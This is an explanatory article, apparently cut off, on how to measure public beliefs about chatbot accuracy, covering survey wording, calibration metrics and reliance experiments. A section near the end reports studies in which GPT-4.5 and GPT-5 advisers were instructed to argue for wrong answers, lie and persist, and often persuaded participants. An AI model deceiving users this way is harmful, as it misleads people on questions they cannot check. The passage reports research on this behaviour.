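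Enock and Margetts recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Of these respondents, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 40% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 in two other British surveys they cite. They warn that their sample is probably more digitally engaged than the population. This affects the trust results because they asked all respondents about trust, and those who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.6 times the odds of trusting them on health.

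A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Weekly users made up about 68% of the sample. Given the 3.6 and the overall figure of 67%, about 76% of weekly users and 47% of everyone else must have trusted chatbots on health. In the 2026 survey that they cite, by Ipsos for the BBC, only 35% of people were weekly users. With that mix, the overall figure would be

0.35 × 76% + 0.65 × 47% ≈ 57%

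The calculation ignores other differences between the samples, but it suggests that the choice of respondents alone could account for about 10 of the 31 points.

Wording also affects the answers. In the same KFF poll, 29% said they trust chatbots at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, 7 points fewer than were confident that the information is accurate. The share who trust chatbots at least a fair amount ranged from 19% for information about politics to 54% for practical tasks such as cooking. When a pollster asks about "AI" in general, as Verasight did, each respondent chooses which of these uses to think about.

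Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports a larger effect of this kind. Of the people who used AI to search, 47% trusted such tools in general to a reasonable or great extent, while 70% to 72% of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot users trusted the product they used a fair amount or a lot. People may well trust the product they have chosen more than AI in general, but the two questions also had different answer options. Another 35% said they trusted the tools in general "to some extent", which might mean much the same as "a fair amount".

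Scales also differ in whether they include a neutral option. The four-point scale that Enock and Margetts used has none, so an undecided person has to lean one way or skip the question. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* offers "neither trust nor distrust". If undecided people choose it, fewer people will be counted as trusting.

These survey results may not conflict. Someone who trusts chatbots "somewhat" could also say that AI can be trusted to be correct "some of the time" and be "not too confident" about its health advice. KFF's figure is also two and a half years old, and both the chatbots and their users have changed since then. Becker's *29% of US adults use AI for health information monthly* reports that the share of American adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in KFF's 2026 survey.

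The 36% and 67% are percentages of people, so they can't be judged too low by comparing them with the percentage of chatbots' health answers that are right. If 78% of answers were right and everybody knew it, the share of people who were "confident" could still be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many think 78% is good enough for health advice.

### Numerical estimates

Of these question forms, only the numerical estimate gives the accuracy gap directly. Few if any surveys of a whole population have asked for one and compared it with an audit of the same product and task. Some people do want this information. When Kelley and colleagues asked what else people would like to know about generative AI, one respondent answered, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong."

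Which? came close to doing such a study. It surveyed 4,189 British adults in September 2025 and separately had experts grade the answers of six AI tools to 40 consumer questions. TBC's *AI tools giving risky consumer advice, warns Which?* (2025) gives the scores, including 64% for ChatGPT. However, Which? combined ratings for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so ChatGPT was not necessarily right 64% of the time. Subtracting this score from the share of users who trust ChatGPT would not give an accuracy gap. To calculate one, Which? would have needed to publish the share of right answers separately and add one question to the survey.

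Experimenters have asked for numerical estimates, though about narrow tasks. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended whether to classify people in images as over or under 21, and participants later estimated how accurate it was. The average estimate was 68.2% in a group given extra information about the AI and 67.0% in the other group, not a statistically significant difference. But individual estimates differed from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 13.8 points in the informed group and 18.4 in the other. The information seems to have improved calibration while leaving the average estimate almost unchanged.

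*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had people estimate how well an AI agent or another person would do on questions about art, video games, cities and math. The AI models ranged from 29% to 90% accurate, and each had a human counterpart with nearly the same score. Researchers can use such pairs to test whether people expect more of an AI than of a similarly accurate human.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a small longitudinal study in which 93.8% of participants said the AI's output on one problem was correct, while objective accuracy was 47.8%. Participants were judging output in front of them, not estimating how many answers are right in general, so the 46-point difference is not an accuracy gap.

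Ordinary people can answer questions about percentages, though their answers vary widely. For *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants estimated how many Americans use chatbots to write messages to others. The average guess was 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the experiment with images had a similar spread. With a standard deviation of 22 points, a random sample of 1,000 people would give an average with a margin of error of

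1.96 × 22/√1,000 ≈ 1.4 points

If the audit has a margin of 2 points, the margin for the accuracy gap is √(1.4² + 2²), or about 2.4 points. That much sampling error is manageable, and a badly worded question can easily cause a larger error.

### What goes wrong with numerical questions

People who have no idea often answer 50%, meaning "fifty-fifty". Suppose that AI is right 85% of the time, and that 80% of respondents know this while the other 20% have no idea and answer 50%. The average answer will be 78%, so the public will seem to underestimate AI's accuracy by 7 points even though everyone with an opinion is correct. If AI were right only half the time, people who answered 50% because they had no idea would seem to know the exact rate.

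A "don't know" option removes some of these answers, but it also lets people who do have a rough idea avoid giving an estimate. The pollster can ask anyone who chooses it for a best guess, and publish the average with and without those guesses. The pollster can also ask people who answer 50% whether they really mean half.

People also tend to round to the nearest 5 or 10. This does little harm in the middle of the scale, but near the top it can hide large relative differences in error rates. Someone who thinks AI is right 97% of the time may say 95% or 100%, which imply one error in 20 or none. If accuracy on some task rose from 96% to 99%, errors would fall by three-quarters, but rounded estimates might not change. For tasks on which AI is this reliable, it is better to ask how many of 1,000 answers are wrong.

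A question with too few possible answers forces people to round. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, participants estimated an AI's accuracy by saying how many of its five guesses were correct. Someone who thought the AI was right 70% of the time had to answer three (60%) or four (80%).

When the pollster doesn't name a product and a task, respondents supply their own. Fortune (2024) describes a businessman in Alabama who uses ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never trust a chatbot with questions about the presidential election. His estimate of how often "AI" is right would depend on which of these tasks came to mind. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) suggests that question order also matters. Its model of how people generalize predicts that seeing a chatbot answer an easy question correctly hardly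 changes people's expectations for a hard one, but that seeing it get the easy question wrong lowers them. A pollster should therefore ask for the estimate before showing or mentioning any errors.

Respondents may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Over half of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said that generative AI makes typos and grammatical errors at least sometimes, and majorities said that it gets facts wrong or doesn't follow instructions. People who count a typo as a mistake will seem to underestimate how often AI is right if the auditor doesn't count typos. The question should define a right answer the same way the auditor does.

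In the survey that Mishra discusses, 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot. Excluding them would be a mistake, because they are part of the public and may act on AI answers they see elsewhere, such as in search summaries. But their estimates rest on hearsay, and combining them with users' estimates can produce an average that describes neither group. For example, if 60% of adults are users who think AI is right 85% of the time, and 40% are non-users who think it is right 50% of the time, the average is 71%. Publishing the two groups' results separately avoids this problem.

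Two tests can reveal problems with the question's wording. In trial interviews, a few dozen people answer aloud and explain how they reached their number. This shows whether they were thinking of ChatGPT or of a robot, and whether they understood "out of 100". In the survey itself, the pollster can randomly ask half the respondents how many answers are right and the other half how many are wrong. If the averages are 78 right and 30 wrong, believed accuracy is 78% or 70% depending on the wording, so a gap of 3 points would mean little.

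Paying people for accurate estimates gives them a reason to think. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, some participants received a flat $0.50 for completing a task that included the estimate, and others were promised $1.50 if their estimate was exactly right. However, rewarding only exact answers encourages people to report the most likely number instead of the average they expect. For example, someone who sees a 40% chance that all five guesses are correct, a 30% chance that three are and a 30% chance that two are expects 3.5 correct guesses on average, but is most likely to win the bonus by answering five. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* instead paid up to $2, with larger bonuses for closer estimates.

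Pollsters can pay bonuses for accurate answers only after the audit has found the true figure. Bonuses might tempt people who answer online to look up a published figure or ask a chatbot, and their answers would then no longer reflect what they already believed. Pollsters could offer the bonus to a random half of the sample to see whether it changes the answers enough to be worth the cost.

### A model questionnaire

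The questions below are for an American survey about the free version of ChatGPT. The pollster should replace the product and tasks with those in the audit, and ask the questions in this order.

1. In the past 30 days, which of these have you used, if any? *The free version of ChatGPT; a paid version of ChatGPT; Google Gemini; Microsoft Copilot; AI summaries at the top of search results; another AI chatbot; none of these; not sure.*

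2. ChatGPT is a computer program that answers questions in writing. Imagine 100 questions about health that American adults typed into the free version of ChatGPT this month. Count an answer as right if it contains no mistake, and leaves nothing out, that would mislead the person who asked. How many of the 100 answers do you think were right? *A number from 0 to 100; don't know.*

3. (If the answer to question 2 was "don't know") If you had to guess, what number would you give? (If it was 50) Which is closer to your view? *I think about half of the answers were right; I'm not sure how many were right.*

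4. Now imagine 100 questions about how, when and where to vote that American adults typed into the free version of ChatGPT this month. Using the same definition, how many of the 100 answers do you think were right? *A number from 0 to 100; don't know.*

5. How much do you trust the free version of ChatGPT to give you correct information about health? *A great deal; a fair amount; not much; not at all; don't know.*

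A random half of the sample should get questions 2 and 4 with "wrong" in place of "right" and the definition reversed. The pollster should then subtract their answers from 100. The follow-up questions need the same change. Swapping the order of the health and voting tasks for some respondents would show whether the first task affects estimates for the second.

The auditor should draw the health and voting questions from what people asked that month, as far as privacy allows, and grade the answers by the definition in question 2. If only a benchmark is available, the pollster should describe its questions to respondents, because their estimate of AI's accuracy on everyday questions can't be compared with its score on hard ones.

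Question 5 has no correct answer, but it can help with interpreting older polls. If people who trust ChatGPT "a fair amount" give figures anywhere from 50% to 95% for how often it is right, we probably can't infer believed accuracy from past surveys of trust. If most of them give figures between 75% and 85%, a rough conversion might be possible for surveys with similar wording.

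## Asking people to judge individual AI answers

Someone who correctly says that 75 of 100 AI answers are right may have no idea which 75. Researchers can test whether people can tell by showing them real AI answers, asking how likely each one is to be right, and comparing the ratings with the truth. The ratings also give a second estimate of how accurate people think AI is, which may not match what the same people say about AI answers in general. A person might say that 70 of 100 health answers are right and then rate every health answer they see as 85% likely to be right, because each one reads well.

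### Four scores

Suppose a person rates how likely each of 100 AI answers is to be right. They rate 60 answers at 90%, and 45 of those are right. They rate the other 40 at 60%, and 20 of those are right. For each answer, *p* is the rating as a decimal (0.9 for 90%), and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Average bias is the accuracy gap for the answers shown:

bias = average of (*p* − *y*)

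The person's average rating is 78% and 65% of the answers are right, so the bias is +13 points.

Expected calibration error measures how far ratings are from the truth at each level of confidence. The researcher groups answers with similar ratings, finds the distance between the average rating and the share that is right in each group, and averages these distances, giving larger groups more weight:

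calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average rating − share right|

The calibration error here is 0.6 × |90 − 75| + 0.4 × |60 − 50| = 13 points. It equals the bias because the person is too optimistic about both groups. If 30 of the 40 answers rated 60% had been right, the bias would be only +3 points, but the calibration error would be 15. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Bench*, the calibration error also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. With all 100 answers in one group, it equals the size of the bias.

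The Brier score needs no groups:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

For this person it is (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36)/100 = 0.230. Lower is better, and people can expect their best score when they report what they believe. If someone believes an answer has a chance *q* of being right but reports *p*, they can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

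Discrimination, which researchers usually call AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 65 right and 35 wrong answers form 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 900 pairs and the same rating in 1,075, so discrimination is (900 + 537.5)/2,275 = 0.63.

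| | The person in the example | Someone who says 65% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +13 points | 0 points |
| Calibration error | 13 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.230 | 0.2275 |
| Discrimination | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The second person can't tell a right answer from a wrong one but still gets a slightly better (lower) Brier score. Sorting answers lowers the first person's score by 0.0150, but overconfidence raises it by 0.0175. If the first person said 75% and 50% instead of 90% and 60%, they would sort the answers just as well and score 0.2125. Publishing only the Brier score would hide this, so researchers should report bias and discrimination separately.

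### Experiments with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) collected such ratings from 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and explanations. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from high-school to professional level. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations.

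| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| People's calibration error | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Model's calibration error | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| People's discrimination | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Model's discrimination | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

People were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at this than others. The models' figures come from their internal confidence, which for a multiple-choice question is the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. Users don't normally see this number, and the explanations evidently conveyed it poorly.

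In a 2025 UC Irvine press release, Steyvers describes the "calibration gap" as a disconnect between what the models know and what people think the models know. This differs from the accuracy gap because it compares people's confidence with the model's. For GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error was only 2.4 points larger than the model's, but people were still off by 16.5 points.

### Do people really overestimate AI?

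Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. Calibration error alone can't establish this, because it ignores whether estimates are too high or too low. Suppose 55% of answers are right, and someone gives a random half of all the answers an 85% chance of being right and the other half a 25% chance. Their average estimate is 55%, so they have no overall bias, but their calibration error is 30 points.

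The study also reports an overconfidence score, which counts only the groups of answers that people rated too highly and multiplies the excess in each group by the rating. Since a rating can't exceed 1, the total excess is at least as large as this score. For GPT-3.5 the score was 22.0 points, so underestimates account for at most 4.4 of the 26.4 points of calibration error. The bias was therefore between +17.6 points (22.0 − 4.4) and +26.4 points. The same reasoning gives a range of about +17 to +29 points for PaLM 2 and 0 to +17 for GPT-4o mini. People clearly overestimated the first two models on these questions, but may hardly have overestimated GPT-4o mini.

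The choice of questions also affects the measured bias. The experimenters wanted questions spread evenly over the models' levels of confidence, so they included far more low-confidence questions than a random draw would have. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they began with and on 63% of the 336 they used. Someone who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would have been calibrated on the full set but 22 points too high in the experiment. Since the measured bias was at most 17 points, people might have underestimated GPT-4o mini on the full set.

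This explanation works less well for the other models. Selection lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 55%, and PaLM 2's only from 51% to 50%. But MMLU is a hard test, and people who mostly ask chatbots for recipes or help with emails may reasonably expect them to be right more than half the time. They would look overconfident in this experiment even if they knew exactly how often AI is right on the questions they usually ask. The data are public, so a researcher could reweight the ratings to match the full sets of questions. But to find out whether people overestimate AI in daily life, researchers would have to run the experiment on everyday questions, ideally with use-weighted accuracy as the comparison.

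Random noise in the ratings can cause a different error. Suppose that people know an AI's accuracy on each task, but a fifth of their ratings are careless clicks that average 50%. On a task where the AI is right 95% of the time, the average rating will be

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

and people will seem to underestimate the AI by 9 points. On a task where it is right 30% of the time, the average rating will be 34%, and they will seem to overestimate it by 4. An experimenter could mistake this for a psychological tendency to overrate weak AI and underrate strong AI. Noise of this kind can't explain the results for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, because their accuracy was already close to 50%. Even if the careless clicks averaged 75%, about two-thirds of all ratings would have to be careless to produce a bias of 17 points at an accuracy of 50%.

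Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with probability ratings and the models of 2026. The closest newer test is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). It used answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. High school graduates saw its answers to problems that few of them could solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, so the true share of right answers was 50%. People who saw only the answers judged 57% of them right, and people who also saw an explanation arguing for each answer judged 66% right. With 25 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points even if all the judgments were independent, so only the 66% is clearly too high.

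These judgments were also yes or no, so they measure believed accuracy poorly. A person who thinks every answer has a 60% chance of being right should say "right" every time, and would then appear to believe that the AI never errs. Discrimination is easier to compare. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it equals the share of judgments that are correct, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.60 across the groups. So on difficult questions, people seem about as bad at spotting a 2025 model's errors as they were at spotting the older models' errors.

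Results might differ for everyday questions, and the bias might run in the other direction on some topics. In an experiment with 5,151 people, *When Should I Trust This?* found that people were skeptical of medical answers, whether or not the chatbot showed its confidence or its sources. But the ratings were not percentages, so we can't tell whether this skepticism was excessive.

### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

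In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across all three models, people gave higher ratings to answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A company could therefore raise believed accuracy by making its chatbot's explanations longer, even if its answers were no more accurate.

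The content of an explanation can matter more than its length. Palod and colleagues had an AI present arguments both for and against each answer. People judged answers correctly 60% of the time with these two-sided explanations, compared with 54% when they saw only the answer. The full record of DeepSeek R1's reasoning also gave 60%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such records persuade people without informing them, but their figures suggest that the records helped people a little, though the groups were too small to settle the matter. People who saw the reasoning accepted many more of the right answers than those who saw only the answer (76% instead of 61%) and hardly any more of the wrong ones (about 55% instead of 53%).

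Explanations also helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test and a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw explanations agreed with 89% of its right answers and recovered from 48% of its wrong ones, the best result on both measures. These questions test logic and supply the facts, so readers can check the argument, which they can seldom do with a trivia answer. But readers don't always check, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people mainly trusted a model when they agreed with its conclusion, even if its reasoning contained flaws.

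In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, expressions of doubt strongly affected people's ratings, which were lowest when the explanation began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for "I am sure". The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it did. Discrimination rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and 0.65 for PaLM 2, and calibration error fell for all three. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. But even averaged over all cut-offs, the results for GPT-3.5 (discrimination of 0.65 and a calibration error of 20 points) were better than with the default explanations.

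Honest wording about uncertainty can be only as informative as the model's confidence. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the average discrimination of models' confidence in published studies, meaning how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.71. At that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding 52% of its right answers.

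The confidence models state can also be badly wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 four-option questions and had them state a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

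People often don't notice when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people identify cities from photos with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI's stated confidence averaged 80%, 26% of people recognized it as overconfident, and when it averaged 60%, 29% recognized it as underconfident. Guessing among the three possible answers would have been right about 33% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers gave feedback on every answer and told participants how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy, but about a quarter still misjudged whether the two matched.

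Some people may read a confidence figure as something other than the chance that the answer is right. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some of the eight participants took a percentage to mean how much of the answer was accurate, or how much of it came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Survey respondents asked for a probability could be confused in the same way, so the question should ask explicitly for the chance that the whole answer is right.

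### What one answer suggests about the next

People also form beliefs about AI from answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed AI was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The resulting 18,972 judgments cover 79 kinds of task.

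For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to cause a change. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. On new random pairs, the model predicted an average 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to estimate how well eight AI models would perform if people used each one only where they expected it to succeed. GPT-4 did best when people needed to be just 50% sure that a model would succeed, but worst when they needed to be 99% sure, because its good answers led people to expect success on questions that it got wrong. In one example of this problem, Meta's Llama 2 correctly calculated a quantity in economics, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic,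 but it then got the arithmetic wrong. The differences at 99% were small, though (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392), and they are based on predicted beliefs about models that are now years old.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people make such mistakes because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. ChatGPT's success on the study's math problems was unrelated to how many humans failed them. Yet for every 10-point rise in the human failure rate, people's estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success fell by about 3 points. People also lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. In a field experiment, parents saw equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot, only some of which were mistakes a reasonable human might make. The stranger mistakes lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's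 performance by 80% more.

Later evidence on easy mistakes is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that made errors on either simple or complex diagrams. People offered less money to use the tool when they had seen more errors, but errors on simple diagrams didn't lower their offers significantly more than errors on complex ones. Participants had seen a summary of the tool's error rate, so they may have had less reason to infer its ability from the kind of error it made.

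People's beliefs about an AI also carry over between tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs about half as much as the evidence warranted. In a survey, an early answer that looks absurd could therefore lower the ratings of later answers. Showing the answers in random order spreads this effect evenly, and waiting until the end to reveal which answers were right reduces it.

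### A short version for a national survey

Forty answers are too many for a national survey. Participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues spent about 48 seconds on each pair of questions, and at that pace eight answers would take a little over six minutes. The pollster should show each answer in full, as it appears in the product, because an answer's length affects how much people believe it. The question could be "How likely is it that this whole answer is right, from 0% to 100%?" It should come with the auditor's definition of a right answer.

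Each respondent's eight answers should be drawn from a larger pool, so that respondents don't all see the same ones. If AI is right 80% of the time, a random sample of eight answers estimates its accuracy with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a sample of 200. If 1,500 respondents each rate eight answers from a pool of 200, every answer gets about 60 ratings. Researchers should calculate calibration error from all respondents' ratings combined, since one person's eight are too few.

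When AI is usually right, a random draw also contains few errors to spot. At 90% accuracy, 43% of respondents would see no wrong answers among their eight. The pollster can instead show everyone four right answers and four wrong ones, and then weight the ratings to restore the true proportions. Suppose people give right answers an average of 84% and wrong ones 74%. Believed accuracy is

0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 74% = 83%

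and the accuracy gap is −7 points. Without the weights, the average rating would be 79% for a set of answers that is 50% right, and the same people would seem to overestimate AI by 29 points.

Each survey needs new answers, because products change and questions leak. Palod and colleagues gave everyone four fixed questions and drew the other four at random. A similar mix suits a repeated survey, because the fixed answers show whether people have become better at judging the same material, and the new ones show how well they judge the current product. Researchers must recheck all the answers just before the survey, since an answer about a deadline or an officeholder can become wrong.

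Respondents who look up the answers will seem very good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to sign a pledge of integrity and told those who rated trivia answers not to look them up. Anthis and colleagues blocked pasting into their survey page, though this doesn't stop anyone from using a phone. A pollster can also display the answers as images, with an alternative for people who use screen readers, and record how long each rating takes and whether the respondent left the page. At the end, the pollster can ask respondents whether they looked anything up and promise that saying yes won't affect their pay.

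Bonuses for accuracy give people more reason to look up answers. Palod and colleagues paid $0.25 for each correct judgment, but their problems were hard to look up or solve. For probability ratings, the registration of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, *Human learning about AI performance*, specifies a binarized scoring rule, under which a more accurate rating gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize. In a national survey with easily searched questions, paying everyone the same is probably safer.

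## Testing whether people follow and check AI answers

Researchers can't tell whether people act on AI's answers just from how accurate people believe AI is, so they also have to watch what people do after getting an answer.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees an AI's answer, and then answers again. The first answer matters because someone who would have said "Paris" anyway has not relied on an AI that says "Paris".

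When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a town has 20,000 people, sees 30,000 from the AI and settles on 25,000 has moved halfway to the AI's answer, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the AI's answer, so researchers can't include those cases.

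In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) used this measure with students who estimated how much of a news article a human had written. The students gave more weight to estimates from GPT-4 than to those of other students. Their estimates improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it. When the advice was far from their first answer, they were more likely to move towards it, but those who did moved a smaller share of the distance. An average weight can hide such differences, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

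The weight also doesn't show whether following the advice was wise, since moving halfway towards a wrong number counts the same as moving halfway towards a right one. For questions with definite answers, researchers can calculate two separate shares:

helpful corrections accepted = times the person switched to the AI's right answer / times the person was wrong and the AI was right

harmful advice resisted = times the person kept their right answer / times the person was right and the AI was wrong

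The under-reliance rate is the share of helpful corrections that people don't accept, and the over-reliance rate is the share of harmful advice that they don't resist.

Suppose four people each disagree with an AI on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 70 of them.

| | Helpful corrections accepted | Harmful advice resisted | Times the person follows the AI | Right answers after advice |
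|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 55 of 70 (79%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 60 | 80 |
| Follows at random | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 60 | 54 |
| Poor judge | 33 of 70 (47%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 60 | 36 |
| Always follows | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 100 | 70 |

The first three people follow the AI equally often but end up with 80, 54 and 36 right answers. The person who always follows it has the worst possible rate of over-reliance, yet does better than the one who follows it at random. People who can't check the AI's answers or tell the right ones from the wrong ones do best by following it every time, as long as it is right in most disagreements.

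An AI's accuracy when it disagrees with someone differs from its measured accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of two-option questions, a person is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, the AI will be right and the person wrong on 32, and the person will be right and the AI wrong on 12. The AI is therefore right in 32 of 44 disagreements, or 73%.

A pollster could run this experiment in a national survey. With those accuracies, 1,500 respondents answering six questions each would together have about 2,880 chances to accept a helpful correction and 1,080 chances to resist harmful advice. If the cases were independent, that would be enough to estimate how often people do each to within about 3 percentage points.

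### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how far to follow a chatbot by using it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard, and participants in the first two experiments got only 49% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

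In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it a right or wrong answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how many participants switched to its answer. "Feedback" means that participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

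| | Adviser was always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant sure and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant sure and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: feedback, participant sure | 90% | 55% | not tested |

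In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the fifth question. With feedback, they followed the adviser that had always been right more often than the one that had never been right. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no difference. The 61% who followed an adviser after seeing it fail four times is less surprising given the researchers' estimate that participants this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance.

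Experiment 3 made it harder for the adviser to change people's minds. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. With feedback, 67% of people gave up their right answer when the adviser had been right four times, and 21% did when it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, but that difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

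Feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but it seems to have made them more likely to follow a good adviser's rare mistake. With feedback, 67% followed its wrong answer, compared with 38% without. Following it may have been reasonable, because the adviser had a perfect record until then, and across the experiments 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

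Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants and often had to argue against their own first answer. Overall, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. When GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% switched to its answer. A perfect record raised this share to 90%, which was not a significant change, while a mixed record lowered it to 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see errors.

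People rarely get such feedback in ordinary use. Someone who finds out whether an answer was right for only one question in every 20 would have to ask 400 questions to learn 20 outcomes. The chance that all 20 answers were right would be 36% if the AI were right 95% of the time and 12% if it were right 90% of the time, so a user who had seen no errors could hardly tell these two accuracies apart. The outcomes people learn may also be unrepresentative, because a recipe that fails is easier to notice than a false claim about history.

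People can sometimes spot errors without feedback, but mostly when they already know the answer. Across the four experiments, people who had been 90% confident of their first answer switched about 17 percentage points more often when the AI argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. For people who had been 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. People probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, so this ability may seldom help them.

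The evidence that people don't learn without feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university. Experiment 4 used adults recruited online, but all of them received feedback. Nobody received money for right answers, and five short conversations in one session are a poor substitute for months of use.

Assigning the answers also makes the test artificial. A chatbot that makes a mistake on its own may correct itself when a user objects, but these advisers had instructions to persist. They conceded in only 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer. The products people use aren't wrong every time, so the adviser in Experiment 2 that was right half the time is somewhat more realistic. People followed it 88% of the time, about as often as the one that was always right.

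### Research with a chatbot or a search engine

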